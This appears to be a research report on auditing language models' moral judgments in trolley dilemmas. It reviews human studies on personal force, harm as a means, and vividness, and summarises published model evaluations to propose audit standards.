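In all four versions of experiment 1a, Joe uses the workman's body as a means. Experiment 2a tested whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect. Each of 366 participants rated one of four dilemmas.

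| | Harm classed as a means | Harm classed as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | Joe turns the trolley onto a loop, where a man's body stops it. | Joe turns the trolley onto a loop, where a heavy weight behind the man stops it. |
| Personal force | Joe pushes a man off a narrow footbridge to get past him to the switch. | Joe runs across the footbridge to the switch and knocks the man off on the way. |

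Participants rated the push less acceptable than each of the other three actions (p = .004, .02 and .0006), which did not differ significantly from one another. The effect of force depended on whether the harm was intended (interaction p = .006). Participants rated knocking a man to his death by running into him about as acceptable as turning the trolley.

The accepted manuscript reports no main effect of force (its average effect across the two columns of the table). But it gives F(1, 329) = 4.85 with p = .29, and that F corresponds to a p of about .03, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. An auditor should not use this result to set the allowed effect, A. Even a correct average would combine a pair in which force lowered approval with a pair in which it didn't.

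Experiment 2b reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from a 2006 study by Cushman, Young and Hauser. When the harm was a means, the average rating was 3.58 without personal force and 2.92 with it. When the harm was a side effect, the averages were 4.25 and 4.53, which did not differ significantly. The interaction was significant again (p = .04), but this result depends heavily on the only three dilemmas that combined personal force with harm as a means.

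The push in experiment 2a is also a doubtful case of using someone. Joe needs the man out of the way but doesn't need his body. By Thomson's test, the plan doesn't use the man, because it would work even better if he weren't there. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that it may explain why people rated this push about as high as opening the trapdoor in experiment 1a.

Joe touches the man in both dilemmas that involve force, so experiment 2a alone can't show whether force or contact interacts with intention. Force is more likely, given the results with the pole and the oar.

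### Replication in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They published their analysis plan in advance and grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, following earlier work by Awad and colleagues. Each participant read a trolley dilemma and then a speedboat dilemma of the same type.

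The table shows how much lower people rated the version with force, on a nine-point scale. For the trolley, it compares the pole with the nearby trapdoor switch.

| Cluster | Trolley, d | Trolley, points | Speedboat, d | Speedboat, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Bago and colleagues called evidence for an effect strong only if the Bayes factor was above 10, which means that the data are more than ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. The smallest of the six Bayes factors for personal force was about 25. They found no evidence that physical contact had an effect.

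The planned analysis excluded 80.6% of the participants, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas or failed a question about the story. That left only 1,569 people for the main trolley comparison. These exclusions could have biased the sample, but the force effect also appeared in every cluster when Bago and colleagues included everyone.

Participants who already knew the dilemmas are arguably the better comparison for language models, whose training data includes a great deal about trolley problems. Including these participants hardly changes the standard for personal force. The drops for the trolley dilemma become 0.79 points in the Eastern cluster, 0.94 in the Southern and 0.65 in the Western.

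The interaction with intention is less certain. In the Western cluster, the drop caused by force was 1.23 points larger when the harm was a means, and the evidence was very strong. The Southern estimate was similar, at 1.00 point, but its Bayes factor of 9.4 fell just short of the threshold. In the Eastern cluster, the estimate was close to zero and the evidence was inconclusive. Only 323 people from that cluster remained in the trolley analysis, although the plan called for at least 1,800. When no participants were excluded, the evidence was strong in the East as well, though only for the trolley dilemma.

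These trolley dilemmas again combined force with contact, because the agent either pushed the man by hand or ran into him. The samples were also mostly young, educated people with internet access, so the results don't show that any of these effects is universal.

### Whether force should count

An auditor who uses people's immediate judgments as the standard can set A from these figures alone. Under any other standard, the auditor needs a reason why force should matter. If force does matter, it is most plausibly as evidence of something else.

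Force may matter because it signals intention. Someone who flips a switch may not know that a man is standing on the trapdoor, but it is hard to push a man off a bridge without noticing him. This could be a good reason to distinguish the two in a trial, where the defendant's intention may be in dispute. But the text of experiment 1a states that Joe understands the situation and acts to save the five, and participants still rated the pole lower than the switch.

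Using force could also be evidence of bad character, but that is a reason to distrust Joe, even if his action was right. An auditor can separate these judgments by asking the model whether the action was acceptable and, in a separate run, whether Joe is trustworthy.

A push might also seem more likely to fail. Greene and colleagues tested for "unconscious realism", in which participants silently replace the stated outcome with a more realistic one. After rating the action, participants estimated how likely the real-life result was to be as described, worse or better. In experiment 1a, those who thought a worse result was more likely approved of the action less (p = .02). The estimates also predicted ratings in experiment 2a.

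Doubts about the outcome may therefore explain some of the disapproval, but not the whole force effect, because the researchers adjusted for these estimates when they compared versions. They also excluded 31 people who said they couldn't or wouldn't suspend disbelief. The researchers warn that participants may have invented their doubts afterwards to justify their ratings, and that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

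Bago and colleagues compared the ratings without such an adjustment and kept people who found the story unrealistic, so their figures may partly reflect responses to risk as well as to force. If an auditor states the outcomes as certain in both versions, the effect in humans will probably be somewhat smaller than those figures, though nobody knows by how much.

Greene and colleagues mention that their results might also be explained by the potential for interaction between agent and victim, since a man who is pushed can push back. Overpowering someone who is fighting for his life may well be worse than killing someone who never notices the danger. If so, the relevant feature is resistance, which doesn't require personal force. For example, a man can cling to the edge of a trapdoor while the agent presses a second switch to open it wider.

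One argument against counting force is that it doesn't seem to give the victim a stronger complaint. The man on the trapdoor could say that Joe killed him, used his body to stop a trolley and never asked his permission. If Joe uses a pole instead, the man could make the same complaints. He could add that Joe's muscles moved him, but it is hard to see why that makes his death any worse, or why the family of the man on the trapdoor should take comfort that a mechanism dropped him.

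An act may be wrong in ways that don't give the victim an extra complaint, such as by expressing contempt or brutalising the person who does it, but neither is a reason to count physical contact itself as morally relevant. Opening a trapdoor under a man treats his life with the same contempt as pushing him. Pushing people may brutalise an agent more than pressing switches does, but that would be a consequence, which the auditor can hold fixed.

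The argument about complaints is therefore convincing for this pair, and it doesn't depend on counting lives. It supports the moral premise Greene needed for his argument against trusting intuitions about pushing. It also creates a problem for philosophers who defend double effect by appealing to intuition. If people object to harm as a means mainly when the agent uses force, those philosophers may also have to accept the doctrine of personal force, which Greene and colleagues call a "normatively ugly bride".

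### Tests on language models

Tests of models have mostly compared broad types of dilemma. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, and impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch that kills one to save many. The models rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, either alone or in discussion with one or two copies of themselves.

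Discussion made the models more willing to approve of harm in the personal dilemmas, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8, but made no significant difference in the impersonal dilemmas. All six models became more approving in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. An auditor who tests models one at a time may therefore misjudge how a system in which several models confer responds to personal harm.

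The result doesn't isolate how the models respond to force. Keshmirian and colleagues define personal dilemmas as involving direct, emotionally charged harm, so force, contact and vividness can all vary between the two groups of stories. In *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues used a narrower label, "personal force", but had no separate label for contact.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a more suitable design in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They varied personal force, harm as a means and benefit to the agent independently, which gave eight versions of each of 23 dilemmas. They tested these on six models that accept images as well as text.

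Yang and colleagues define personal force in terms of direct physical contact, though they cite the 2009 experiments that distinguished the two. They also apply the label very loosely. In one dilemma, they classify calling the parents of a friend who is self-harming as personal force. They report how the models responded to harm as a means and to self-benefit, but give no estimate for personal force. They analysed only statistically significant effects, so personal force may have had no clear effect, but the omission could have another explanation.

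Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, varied how the agent intervenes in the same choice between five lives and one. Their 15 methods include a lever, a crowbar, bribery and a military order. The crowbar requires muscular effort, but the agent uses it on the rail, so none of the methods applies personal force to the victim. They also kept only one response per prompt from one small model, which is too little data to estimate the effect of any single method.

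The crowbar would still make a useful control. If a model approved less of diverting the trolley with a crowbar than with a button, it would be responding to effort or to violent-sounding words, since the agent doesn't use force on anyone in either case.

Other tests from 2026 do not vary personal force. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers consequentialist framing, emotional salience and closeness of relationships. The footbridge prompts in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* change the wording, but the act is always a push.

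None of these tests separates force from contact, and none measures the effect of changing force alone. There may be no published test of a language model that does. The experiment itself would be simple, because the three nearby versions from experiment 1a are enough to calculate two effects:

E(force) = J(pole) − J(nearby switch)

E(contact) = J(hands) − J(pole).

The effects of personal force and physical contact add up to the difference between pushing by hand and using the switch. Suppose a model rates the switch at 6.0, the pole at 5.2 and the hands at 3.2 on the nine-point scale. Force accounts for 0.8 of the 2.8-point drop, and contact for the other 2.0. Another model might rate the three versions at 6.0, 3.2 and 3.2. Its total drop is the same, but force accounts for all of it. An auditor who compared only the hands with the switch couldn't tell the two models apart.

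The auditor should compare models with people in rating points rather than standard deviations. People's ratings in the 45-country study had a standard deviation of about two points, while a model may give almost the same rating in every run. If a model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, a drop of half a point would give d = 2, far above the human figures, even though the drop is at the low end of the human range in points.

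### The allowed effect under each standard

The table gives A for two pairs in which the victim dies as a means and everything else stays fixed.

| Standard | Force: a pole instead of a nearby trapdoor switch | Contact: bare hands instead of a pole |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate judgments | A drop of about 0.5 to 1.2 points out of nine, depending on the population and story | No effect established, though a small drop is possible |
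| People's considered judgments | Probably zero | Probably zero |
| Consequences | Zero | Zero |
| Deontological theory | Zero under all seven positions considered earlier | Zero, or close to it if unwanted touch is a small additional wrong |
| The model's own principle | Whatever the model commits itself to before the test | Whatever the model commits itself to before the test |
| Anthropic's constitution | Undetermined | Undetermined |

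The entries for considered judgments rely on Cushman and Greene's observation about direct physical force. A large survey that presents the pole and trapdoor cases side by side would be better evidence.

An auditor can largely avoid choosing between moral standards when judging the effect of physical contact. If a model's approval falls by two points when the agent uses his hands instead of the pole, neither the human data nor any of the theories supports a drop of that size. The auditor can call it spurious and include the two versions in a consistency test. This applies to dilemmas about killing, but not to those about touch itself, such as whether to examine a patient who has refused.

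Whether a model passes the audit on personal force depends on the standard used. A model that rates the pole case 0.8 points below the trapdoor case matches people's immediate judgments but fails the consequentialist and deontological standards. A model that rates the two cases equally passes those two standards but is not sensitive enough to force by the human standard. A model that rates the pole case three points lower fails all three.

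The stronger arguments support setting A at zero for force, if both versions state the same intention, outcome and resistance. The auditor should still report whether a model's drop falls within the human range, because a model that shares a common human reaction has a different problem from one that exaggerates it. When the harm is a side effect, even the human standard gives little support for a drop, because force had no significant effect on such cases in Greene and colleagues' experiments. The Eastern results were inconclusive, so it is unclear whether this is true everywhere.

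## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In the loop pair, the man on the track dies whether his body or the heavy weight behind him stops the trolley. Suppose a model approves of turning the trolley in 80% of runs when the weight stops it and in 50% when the man's body does. A consequentialist auditor marks the 30-point drop as an error because the same people live and die in both cases. An auditor who applies the doctrine of double effect expects a drop and would fail a model that approved of both equally often.

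No model can satisfy both auditors, because one requires the observed effect, E, to be zero and the other requires it to be negative. The only result they both reject is a positive E, which means that approval rises when the harm is a means. Personal force was a simpler case, because consequentialists and the deontologists considered earlier agree that it doesn't matter morally in itself.

### The loop case

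Thomson introduced the loop case in 1985 to challenge the idea that some rescues are wrong because they use a person. In the ordinary switch case, turning the trolley saves the five whether or not the man is on the side track. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main line, so without the man to stop it, the trolley would come round and hit the five from the other side. Thomson couldn't believe that a few extra metres of track, which the trolley never reaches, make a major moral difference.

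Many people seem to agree with her. In the 42-country survey, average approval fell by only 9 points from the switch to the loop, and by another 21 from the loop to the footbridge. If people objected to the footbridge push mainly because it uses the man, the loop should have lost more support.

A follower of Quinn can accept this result, because saving five lives may be enough to justify harm as a means. So the auditor has to vary the number of lives to find out whether a model that approves of the loop case follows Quinn's doctrine.

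Kamm's more ambitious reply distinguishes doing something because it will have an effect from doing it in order to produce that effect. A host who wants to have fun may throw a party only because the guests will feel grateful and help clean up, but she doesn't throw it in order to make them grateful. Similarly, the agent turns the trolley to remove the threat in front of the five. Turning it creates a new threat from behind, and the agent goes ahead because the man will block the trolley before it reaches them. On this view the agent doesn't intend to hit the man, so approving of turning the trolley in the loop case isn't a counterexample to double effect.

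Kamm's reply makes the loop a poor test of the doctrine. If she is right, the agent doesn't intend the collision in either version, so double effect no longer requires judging one less permissible than the other. An auditor can avoid the problem with a different pair. A man and a weight stand on the same trapdoor above the track, and a switch drops both. In one version the weight is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and the man dies beside it. In the other the weight is too light, so his body has to stop the trolley. The agent drops the man in order to block the trolley only in the second version.

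### What the pusher intends

Even the footbridge case is not clearly one of harm as a means. The pusher needs the man's body to block the trolley but doesn't need him to die, so the pusher could claim to intend only the blocking and merely foresee the death. If that claim succeeds, the death is a side effect, as in the switch case, and the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to judge the two cases differently.

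Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Foot raised it in 1967 with a party of explorers trapped in a cave behind a fat man stuck in the exit. The explorers have dynamite, and could argue that they want only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought this argument was ridiculous, and most defenders of the doctrine reply that an effect so close to what the agent aims at counts as intended. They have had trouble saying how close the effect must be. Being blown to pieces is hardly a separate event from dying, but a man hit by a trolley might survive.

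Quinn's revision is the best reply because it doesn't need a measure of closeness. The agent has to intend only the victim's involvement, and the pusher can't deny intending that. This report follows Quinn on this point and counts harm as a means if the plan can't work without affecting the victim, even if it could work without his death. One drawback is that the revised distinction doesn't separate a pusher who wants the man dead from one who hopes he will survive, a difference some people care about.

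An audit's result can reverse depending on how the auditor interprets intention. A model that treats the footbridge and switch cases alike passes under the narrowest interpretation but fails under Quinn's.

### Scanlon's objection

In *Moral Dimensions*, T. M. Scanlon (2008) argues that the doctrine mistakes a judgment about the agent for a judgment about the act. He imagines an air force commander who describes a planned raid to the prime minister. The raid will destroy an arms factory and kill civilians nearby, and their deaths will probably also weaken public support for the war. If the commander asks whether the raid is permissible, it would be strange for the prime minister to say that it depends on what the commander intends. Permissibility depends on what the raid will do and on the reasons for and against it. The commander's intention shows what kind of person he is and how well he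 decided.

One reply is that intentions sometimes seem to make acts wrong. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of her race acts wrongly, while one who rejects her over unpaid rent may not. Scanlon can accept such examples because he allows that an agent's reasons may affect what an act means to others, but he denies that this explains the difference between the trolley cases.

A better reply to Scanlon is that, in trolley cases, the distinction need not depend on anyone's state of mind. The physical setup determines whether the body or the weight stops the trolley, and two agents with the same motives can face either version. Kamm bases her principle on this kind of causal difference. Scanlon's argument is therefore strong against the traditional doctrine, which makes permissibility depend on intention, but much weaker against a causal version.

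An auditor can separate the intention-based version of the distinction from the causal version by changing only the agent's motive. In both cases a bystander turns the trolley from five people onto one, but in the second he does it because he has long wanted that one man dead. On the traditional doctrine, approval of the act should fall. On Scanlon's view and on a purely causal one, it should stay the same, although the model should judge the bystander much more harshly. A prompt that asks whether "he did the right thing" mixes the question of whether the act was permissible with the question of how to judge him.

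### How strongly people respond

People draw the distinction more readily than they explain it. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) investigated the principles that harm is worse when caused by action than by omission, as a means than as a side effect, and with physical contact than without it. According to the abstract, people generally appealed to action and contact when they justified their judgments, but not to the means principle. Because people gave contact as a reason, it is also less certain that they would reject it on reflection.

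Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used a large online sample to test whether judgments that fit double effect come from conscious reasoning. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest another possible source. They found that the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect also affects how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that these representations help explain its effect on moral judgment. This finding doesn't favour either consequentialists or defenders of double effect. A consequentialist could take it as evidence that the moral response is a by-product of how people think about action in general, but a defender of double effect would expect people to work out what an agent intended before judging the act.

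For the size of the effect, the broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Feltz and May (2017), *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*. They undertook it partly because some studies had failed to find any difference, especially without personal contact. Feltz and May combined 101 effects from 24,058 participants, including unpublished results:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
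|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.06 |
| Standardised mean change | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Log odds ratio | 1.59 | 1.15 to 2.02 |

They call the overall difference small, although by the usual convention a standardised difference above 0.8 is large. The log odds ratio of 1.59 in the last row is the easiest figure to apply to approval rates. It means that the odds of approval are about 4.9 times as high when the harm is a side effect as when it is a means. If 80% of people approve of a harm as a side effect, about 45% would approve of it as a means.

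That average combines cases with and without contact. Feltz and May found that contact, which typically involves personal force, influenced the size of the effect most. An auditor who used 1.59 as the standard for a pair without contact would probably set A too high.

### What remains without personal force

Earlier experiments suggest that some effect of the distinction between means and side effect remains, but they don't establish its size. In the ratings from Cushman and colleagues' study that Greene's group reanalysed, when no personal force was involved, harm as a means scored 0.67 points lower than harm as a side effect. With personal force, the gap was 1.61 points. Greene's group found no significant difference between the body and weight versions of the loop case.

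Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, tried to separate the effects of the two features. In their preregistered third experiment, they assigned each of 300 participants to one of four combinations of the features and asked them whether they would perform each harmful act themselves. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers in the ten dilemmas where acting had the better outcome.

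| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 78% | 56% | −22 points |
| Personal | 66% | 41% | −25 points |

In both rows, making the harm a means divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.8. Ludwig and colleagues found no interaction between the features (p = .885). Their second experiment, with 88 participants, had found an interaction in the opposite direction to Greene's, in which force lowered approval only when the harm was a side effect. They concluded that this was probably a false positive.

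Two features of the materials weaken the 22-point drop as an answer to the question. The means dilemmas and the side-effect dilemmas were different stories, so other differences between them could account for part of the drop. The label "personal" was also very broad. It covered a driver who steers into an old woman but not one who steers into a scaffold that collapses on her, though neither driver applies muscular force to her. The experiment therefore shows that a large means effect can occur without pushing, but it doesn't provide a value of A for the trapdoor pair.

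Other evidence suggests that the distinction isn't confined to violence. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared means and side effects for twelve kinds of wrongdoing, including theft, pollution and cheating. When participants rated how wrong each act was, they rated the means version worse for roughly half of the twelve kinds. When they had to say which of two acts was worse, they chose the means version for all twelve. The second result matters for a standard based on considered judgments, because participants could compare the versions directly and still drew the distinction. However, a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a clear majority.

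The human standard therefore supports some drop without personal force, but estimates range from no detectable drop to more than 20 points. An auditor should measure A on the exact pair used in the audit.

### Two ways to produce the same drop

Approval can fall because people become more averse to the harm or because they give less weight to the benefit. Ludwig and colleagues tried to separate these two causes with a second version of each dilemma, in which the harm no longer served the greater good. For example, a driver could avoid a mother and child only by steering into a group of children.

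Their method, process dissociation, estimates two probabilities. U is the probability that outcomes decide the answer. D is the probability that aversion to harm decides it when outcomes don't. If R₁ is the share of refusals when acting has the worse outcome, and R₂ the share when it has the better one, then

R₁ = U + (1 − U)D and R₂ = (1 − U)D,

so U = R₁ − R₂ and D = R₂ / (1 − U).

In the impersonal dilemmas of the third experiment, D was 0.42 for harm as a side effect and 0.56 for harm as a means, while U was 0.50 for side effects and 0.25 for means. The researchers had predicted that only D would change, but all three experiments contradicted this prediction. When harm was a means, people were more averse to it, and their answers depended less on whether it did any good.

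An auditor could run the same analysis on a model, but a fall in U doesn't necessarily show a failure to think about consequences. Someone who believes using people is always wrong refuses in both versions, so R₁ and R₂ are both 1 and U is zero. That person may fully understand the consequences and believe they can't justify the act.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out another ambiguity: refusing to push may reflect a general reluctance to act. They suggest a case in which a man is about to fall from the bridge into the trolley's path, where his body would save the five, and a bystander can catch his arm. A model that refuses to push but would catch the man is protecting him, while one that would do neither may simply prefer inaction. The case is a useful control when a model rejects both versions of a means pair.

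### Tests on models

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would throw the lever in the switch case, while the eighth declined to choose. It concludes from the switch and footbridge answers that models treat personal force and intention as morally significant, as people do. But the two cases differ in both factors, so comparing them can't separate their effects.

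*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier benchmark, OffTheRails, which used templates to vary the causal structure directly. In the means template, the action causes a harm that brings about the good, while in the side-effect template the action causes the harm and the good separately. The templates also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the resulting eight conditions for 50 scenarios, producing 400 items.

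The researchers tested people on only ten of the scenarios, or 80 items. One group of 80 participants rated how good or bad the outcomes were, and their ratings didn't differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions. Another 100 participants judged the items with mild harms. When the harm was a means, they rated the action slightly less permissible (a contrast of −0.09, with a 95% credible interval from −0.16 to −0.03) and gave higher ratings for whether the agent intended the harm (0.19, from 0.11 to 0.27). GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern on the same ten scenarios, although they often chose the neutral or lowest possible rating for intention.

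The closeness debate helps explain why an item's label may not match its causal structure. In one item, an architect called Noor renovates a park "as a means to" improve its facilities, which deprives residents of the space and disappoints them. The plan doesn't need anyone to be disappointed, and would go more smoothly if nobody used the park, so by Thomson's test the residents' loss is a side effect. A model that gives the item a lower rating could be responding to the phrase "as a means to" rather than to the causal structure. Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions at once, so they had it write them separately. As a result, the two versions may also differ in other ways.

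Both models are now several generations old. The closest later test is the 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. When the models read the dilemmas as text, making the harm a means generally lowered their willingness to act. For LLaMA-3.2-90B the log odds fell by 0.42, enough to reduce a 50% chance of acting to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect. (The drop weakened or disappeared when the models saw the dilemmas as images.)

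Feltz and May's human average would give about 17% from the same 50% starting point, so LLaMA's response looks weak. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues' dilemmas include conflicts over loyalty and fairness as well as lives.

The May 2026 comparison *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* covers newer models and includes the switch, loop and footbridge cases. The table shows the majority verdict from three runs without extended reasoning.

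| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

These answers fit three standards. Gemini's match simple consequentialism. Claude's and GPT-5.5's are what double effect requires if the loop uses the man as a means. Both models also approved of the switch, so they weren't just refusing to act. DeepSeek's and Qwen's answers on the loop match Thomson's 1985 view and most people's judgment, but these two models could also have been responding to the push.

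One wording of each case is weak evidence, particularly for dilemmas that are common in the models' training data. The disagreement is still informative, because an auditor who accepts the doctrine of double effect would pass Claude and GPT-5.5 and fail Gemini, while a consequentialist auditor would do the reverse.

### The reasons models give

All four models that rejected the footbridge push gave the reason that it used the stranger as a means. For DeepSeek and Qwen, this reason is hard to reconcile with their approval of the loop, where the rescue normally depends on the man just as much. Their answers may reflect something like Kamm's distinction, or the push itself may have triggered the rejection, with the familiar Kantian phrase added afterwards.

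The same comparison gives other grounds for caution. Each model had to label its own answer with an ethical framework. GPT-5.5 labelled its approval of the switch utilitarian, yet part of its justification was that the worker isn't used as a means in the way some other victims are, which is not a utilitarian reason. Across 100 scenarios, turning on extended reasoning changed every model's framework labels more often than its verdicts (9% to 19% of labels, compared with 1% to 9% of verdicts).

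The study also compared the labels with ethical keywords in the reasoning that the providers disclosed. The labels and keywords matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The Claude figure means little, because only 25 of its 286 traces contained any of the keywords, and a model can reason about a person's dignity or autonomy without using philosophical terms. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

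The reasons a model gives also depend on when it has to give them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. After reading about 100 responses, they listed 16 rationales and called the list MoralLens. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally. Another language model then sorted the reasons into these categories.

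For each model, Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share of its rationales from the consequentialist share. The average gap was 0.05 when models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first, so explanations given after the decision were more consequentialist. Yet the models that decided first were less likely to save the larger group. The researchers suggest that these models may choose by learned associations and then construct a justification. Reasons given beforehand also correlated more strongly with the decisions, which makes them better evidence, though the researchers caution that even a model's step-by-step reasoning may not produce its answer.

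MoralLens can't be used to measure how often models' answers raise the objection to using people, because none of its 16 rationales covers that objection and its car dilemmas don't vary whether a death is a means or a side effect. To test whether the objection affects Qwen's verdicts, an auditor should use the trapdoor case, in which a man and a weight drop together. If Qwen allows the agent to open the trapdoor when the weight stops the trolley, but not when the man's body has to stop it, those verdicts fit the reason it gave in the footbridge case. If it allows both, the push more likely explains its refusal in the footbridge case.

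## Vividness

Unlike force, contact and the use of someone's body, vividness is a feature of the description rather than of what the agent does. A more vivid description often contains more information, so vividness is harder to dismiss as spurious than it looks. For example, an auditor who adds a scream to a dilemma also tells the model that the man was conscious when the trolley hit him.

### Four kinds of vividness

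At least four different changes can make a dilemma more vivid, and some of them add more facts than others.

| What the auditor changes | Example | New facts about the case |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete detail about the harm | The plain version has the man die. The vivid version has the trolley crush his legs, and he dies an hour later. | Often. This death is slower and more painful. |
| Emotive wording | The trolley "slaughters" the man instead of killing him. | Rarely, though a loaded word can hint at cruelty or blame. |
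| Pictures | A drawing of the scene accompanies or replaces the text. | Sometimes. A drawing may show the man's age, his build or how close he is. |
| Unrelated emotional material | A story about a foul smell comes before the dilemma. | None. |

Unrelated material isn't strictly a way of presenting the harm, but it makes a useful comparison because it leaves the case itself alone.

For the other three, the auditor can ask whether a careful reader of the plain version could have inferred the addition. Such a reader could infer broken bones from a collision with a trolley, but not an hour of dying. If the reader couldn't have inferred the addition, the two versions differ in suffering as well as vividness, and even a consequentialist can't assume that the allowed effect, A, is zero.

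### Vivid descriptions and mental pictures

The problem affects one of the main experiments on people, reported in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008). In it, 71 undergraduates each read 14 dilemmas about harming one person to save others. Each dilemma had a standard version, a vivid version with a sentence or two added about the harm, and a "catastrophe" version that put 20 people at risk instead of six. Nobody saw the same dilemma twice. On a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), average willingness to act was 0.45 in the standard versions, 0.37 in the vivid ones and 0.54 in the catastrophes. The extra sentences lowered willingness by 0.08, about as much as putting 14 more people at risk raised it (0.09).

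Many of those sentences add facts. Willingness fell by an average of 0.09 in the nine vivid versions where somebody pleads, cries or struggles, and by only 0.02 in the five where the agent tries not to picture the death. Bartels didn't test this difference, and with about 24 people per version it could be due to chance, but the wording could plausibly explain the largest drops. Willingness to execute a fellow hostage fell from 0.53 to 0.19 when the text added a knife and the hostages' screams. Willingness to throw an injured man off a life raft fell from 0.56 to 0.31. In the standard version, he might die either way, while the vivid one added that he couldn't swim in his condition and knew he would drown.

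In the footbridge case, which added only imagery, willingness rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.16. An auditor who uses human judgment as the standard therefore shouldn't take the overall drop of 0.08 as A for a pair whose facts are the same. The right value may be much closer to zero.

People also form mental images that the text doesn't supply. *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios* (Amit and Greene, 2015), the Spanish translation of their 2012 article *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, reports three experiments on such imagery. In the first, 51 people took matched tests of visual and verbal memory. Those who did relatively better on the visual test approved less of sacrificing one person to save several (r = −0.37).

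The second experiment interfered with the imagery. About 40 people judged dilemmas while tracking a sequence of shapes, a sequence of shape names, or nothing. Tracking shapes, which occupies visual memory, made people more willing to approve of the sacrifice than tracking names or nothing did. Tracking names made no significant difference.

The third asked 342 people what they had pictured. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant picturing the one victim and the five others equally vividly and lower numbers meant picturing the victim more vividly. The average was 2.8 for the footbridge case and 3.8 for the switch case. This difference in imagery explained only part of the gap in approval between the cases. Greene's explanation, in WGBH's *Why mental pictures can sway your moral judgment* (2012), is that people picture the event they read about and then "respond emotionally to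 that picture".

Amit and Greene conclude that imagery favours one side of a dilemma, because people picture the person they would harm more than the people they would save. This imbalance makes imagery matter more to an audit. An auditor can test a model for a similar imbalance with four versions of a dilemma: one plain, one that describes the single death in detail, one that describes the five deaths in detail, and one that does both. If approval of the sacrifice falls in the second version, rises in the third and returns to its original level in the fourth, the model is probably favouring whichever victims are described in more detail.

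### Upsetting cases and disapproval

Vivid cases might lower approval because they are more upsetting. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) measured emotional arousal and approval separately in *Moral judgment reloaded*. They revised 46 published dilemmas about killing someone to save more people. In one experiment, 62 students rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was, from 1 to 7. In another, 43 students rated whether they would do what each dilemma proposed, also from 1 to 7.

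| Difference between dilemmas | Change in arousal | Change in willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent inflicts the harm directly | +0.09 | −0.65 |
| Acting also saves the agent's own life | +0.32 | +0.23 |
| The harm is a means instead of a side effect | Not significant | −0.31 |
| The victim would have died anyway | Not significant | +0.48 |

Dilemmas that threatened the agent's own life were more arousing, yet people were more willing to act in them. Whether the victim would have died anyway had a large effect on willingness to act but no detectable effect on arousal. The result for harm used as a means is harder to interpret, because it averages opposite tendencies in dilemmas that did and didn't threaten the agent. The dilemmas also had different storylines, so none of these results isolates one feature. Still, they count against using a case's emotional intensity to predict how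 far approval will fall, and even more against using it to decide how far approval should fall.

### Distortion or information

One view is that vividness distorts judgment because it changes what readers attend to without changing the facts. In the usual vivid version, only the one victim screams, although the five people on the main track would scream too. A writer could reverse the effect by describing their deaths in detail and only mentioning his. It is hard to believe that the man's claim to be left alone depends on which deaths the writer describes in detail. Bartels's results partly fit this view. People who relied more on deliberation than on intuition were more willing to sacrifice one person for the others, and this correlation was strongest in the vivid versions (0.47, compared with 0.20 in the standard ones).

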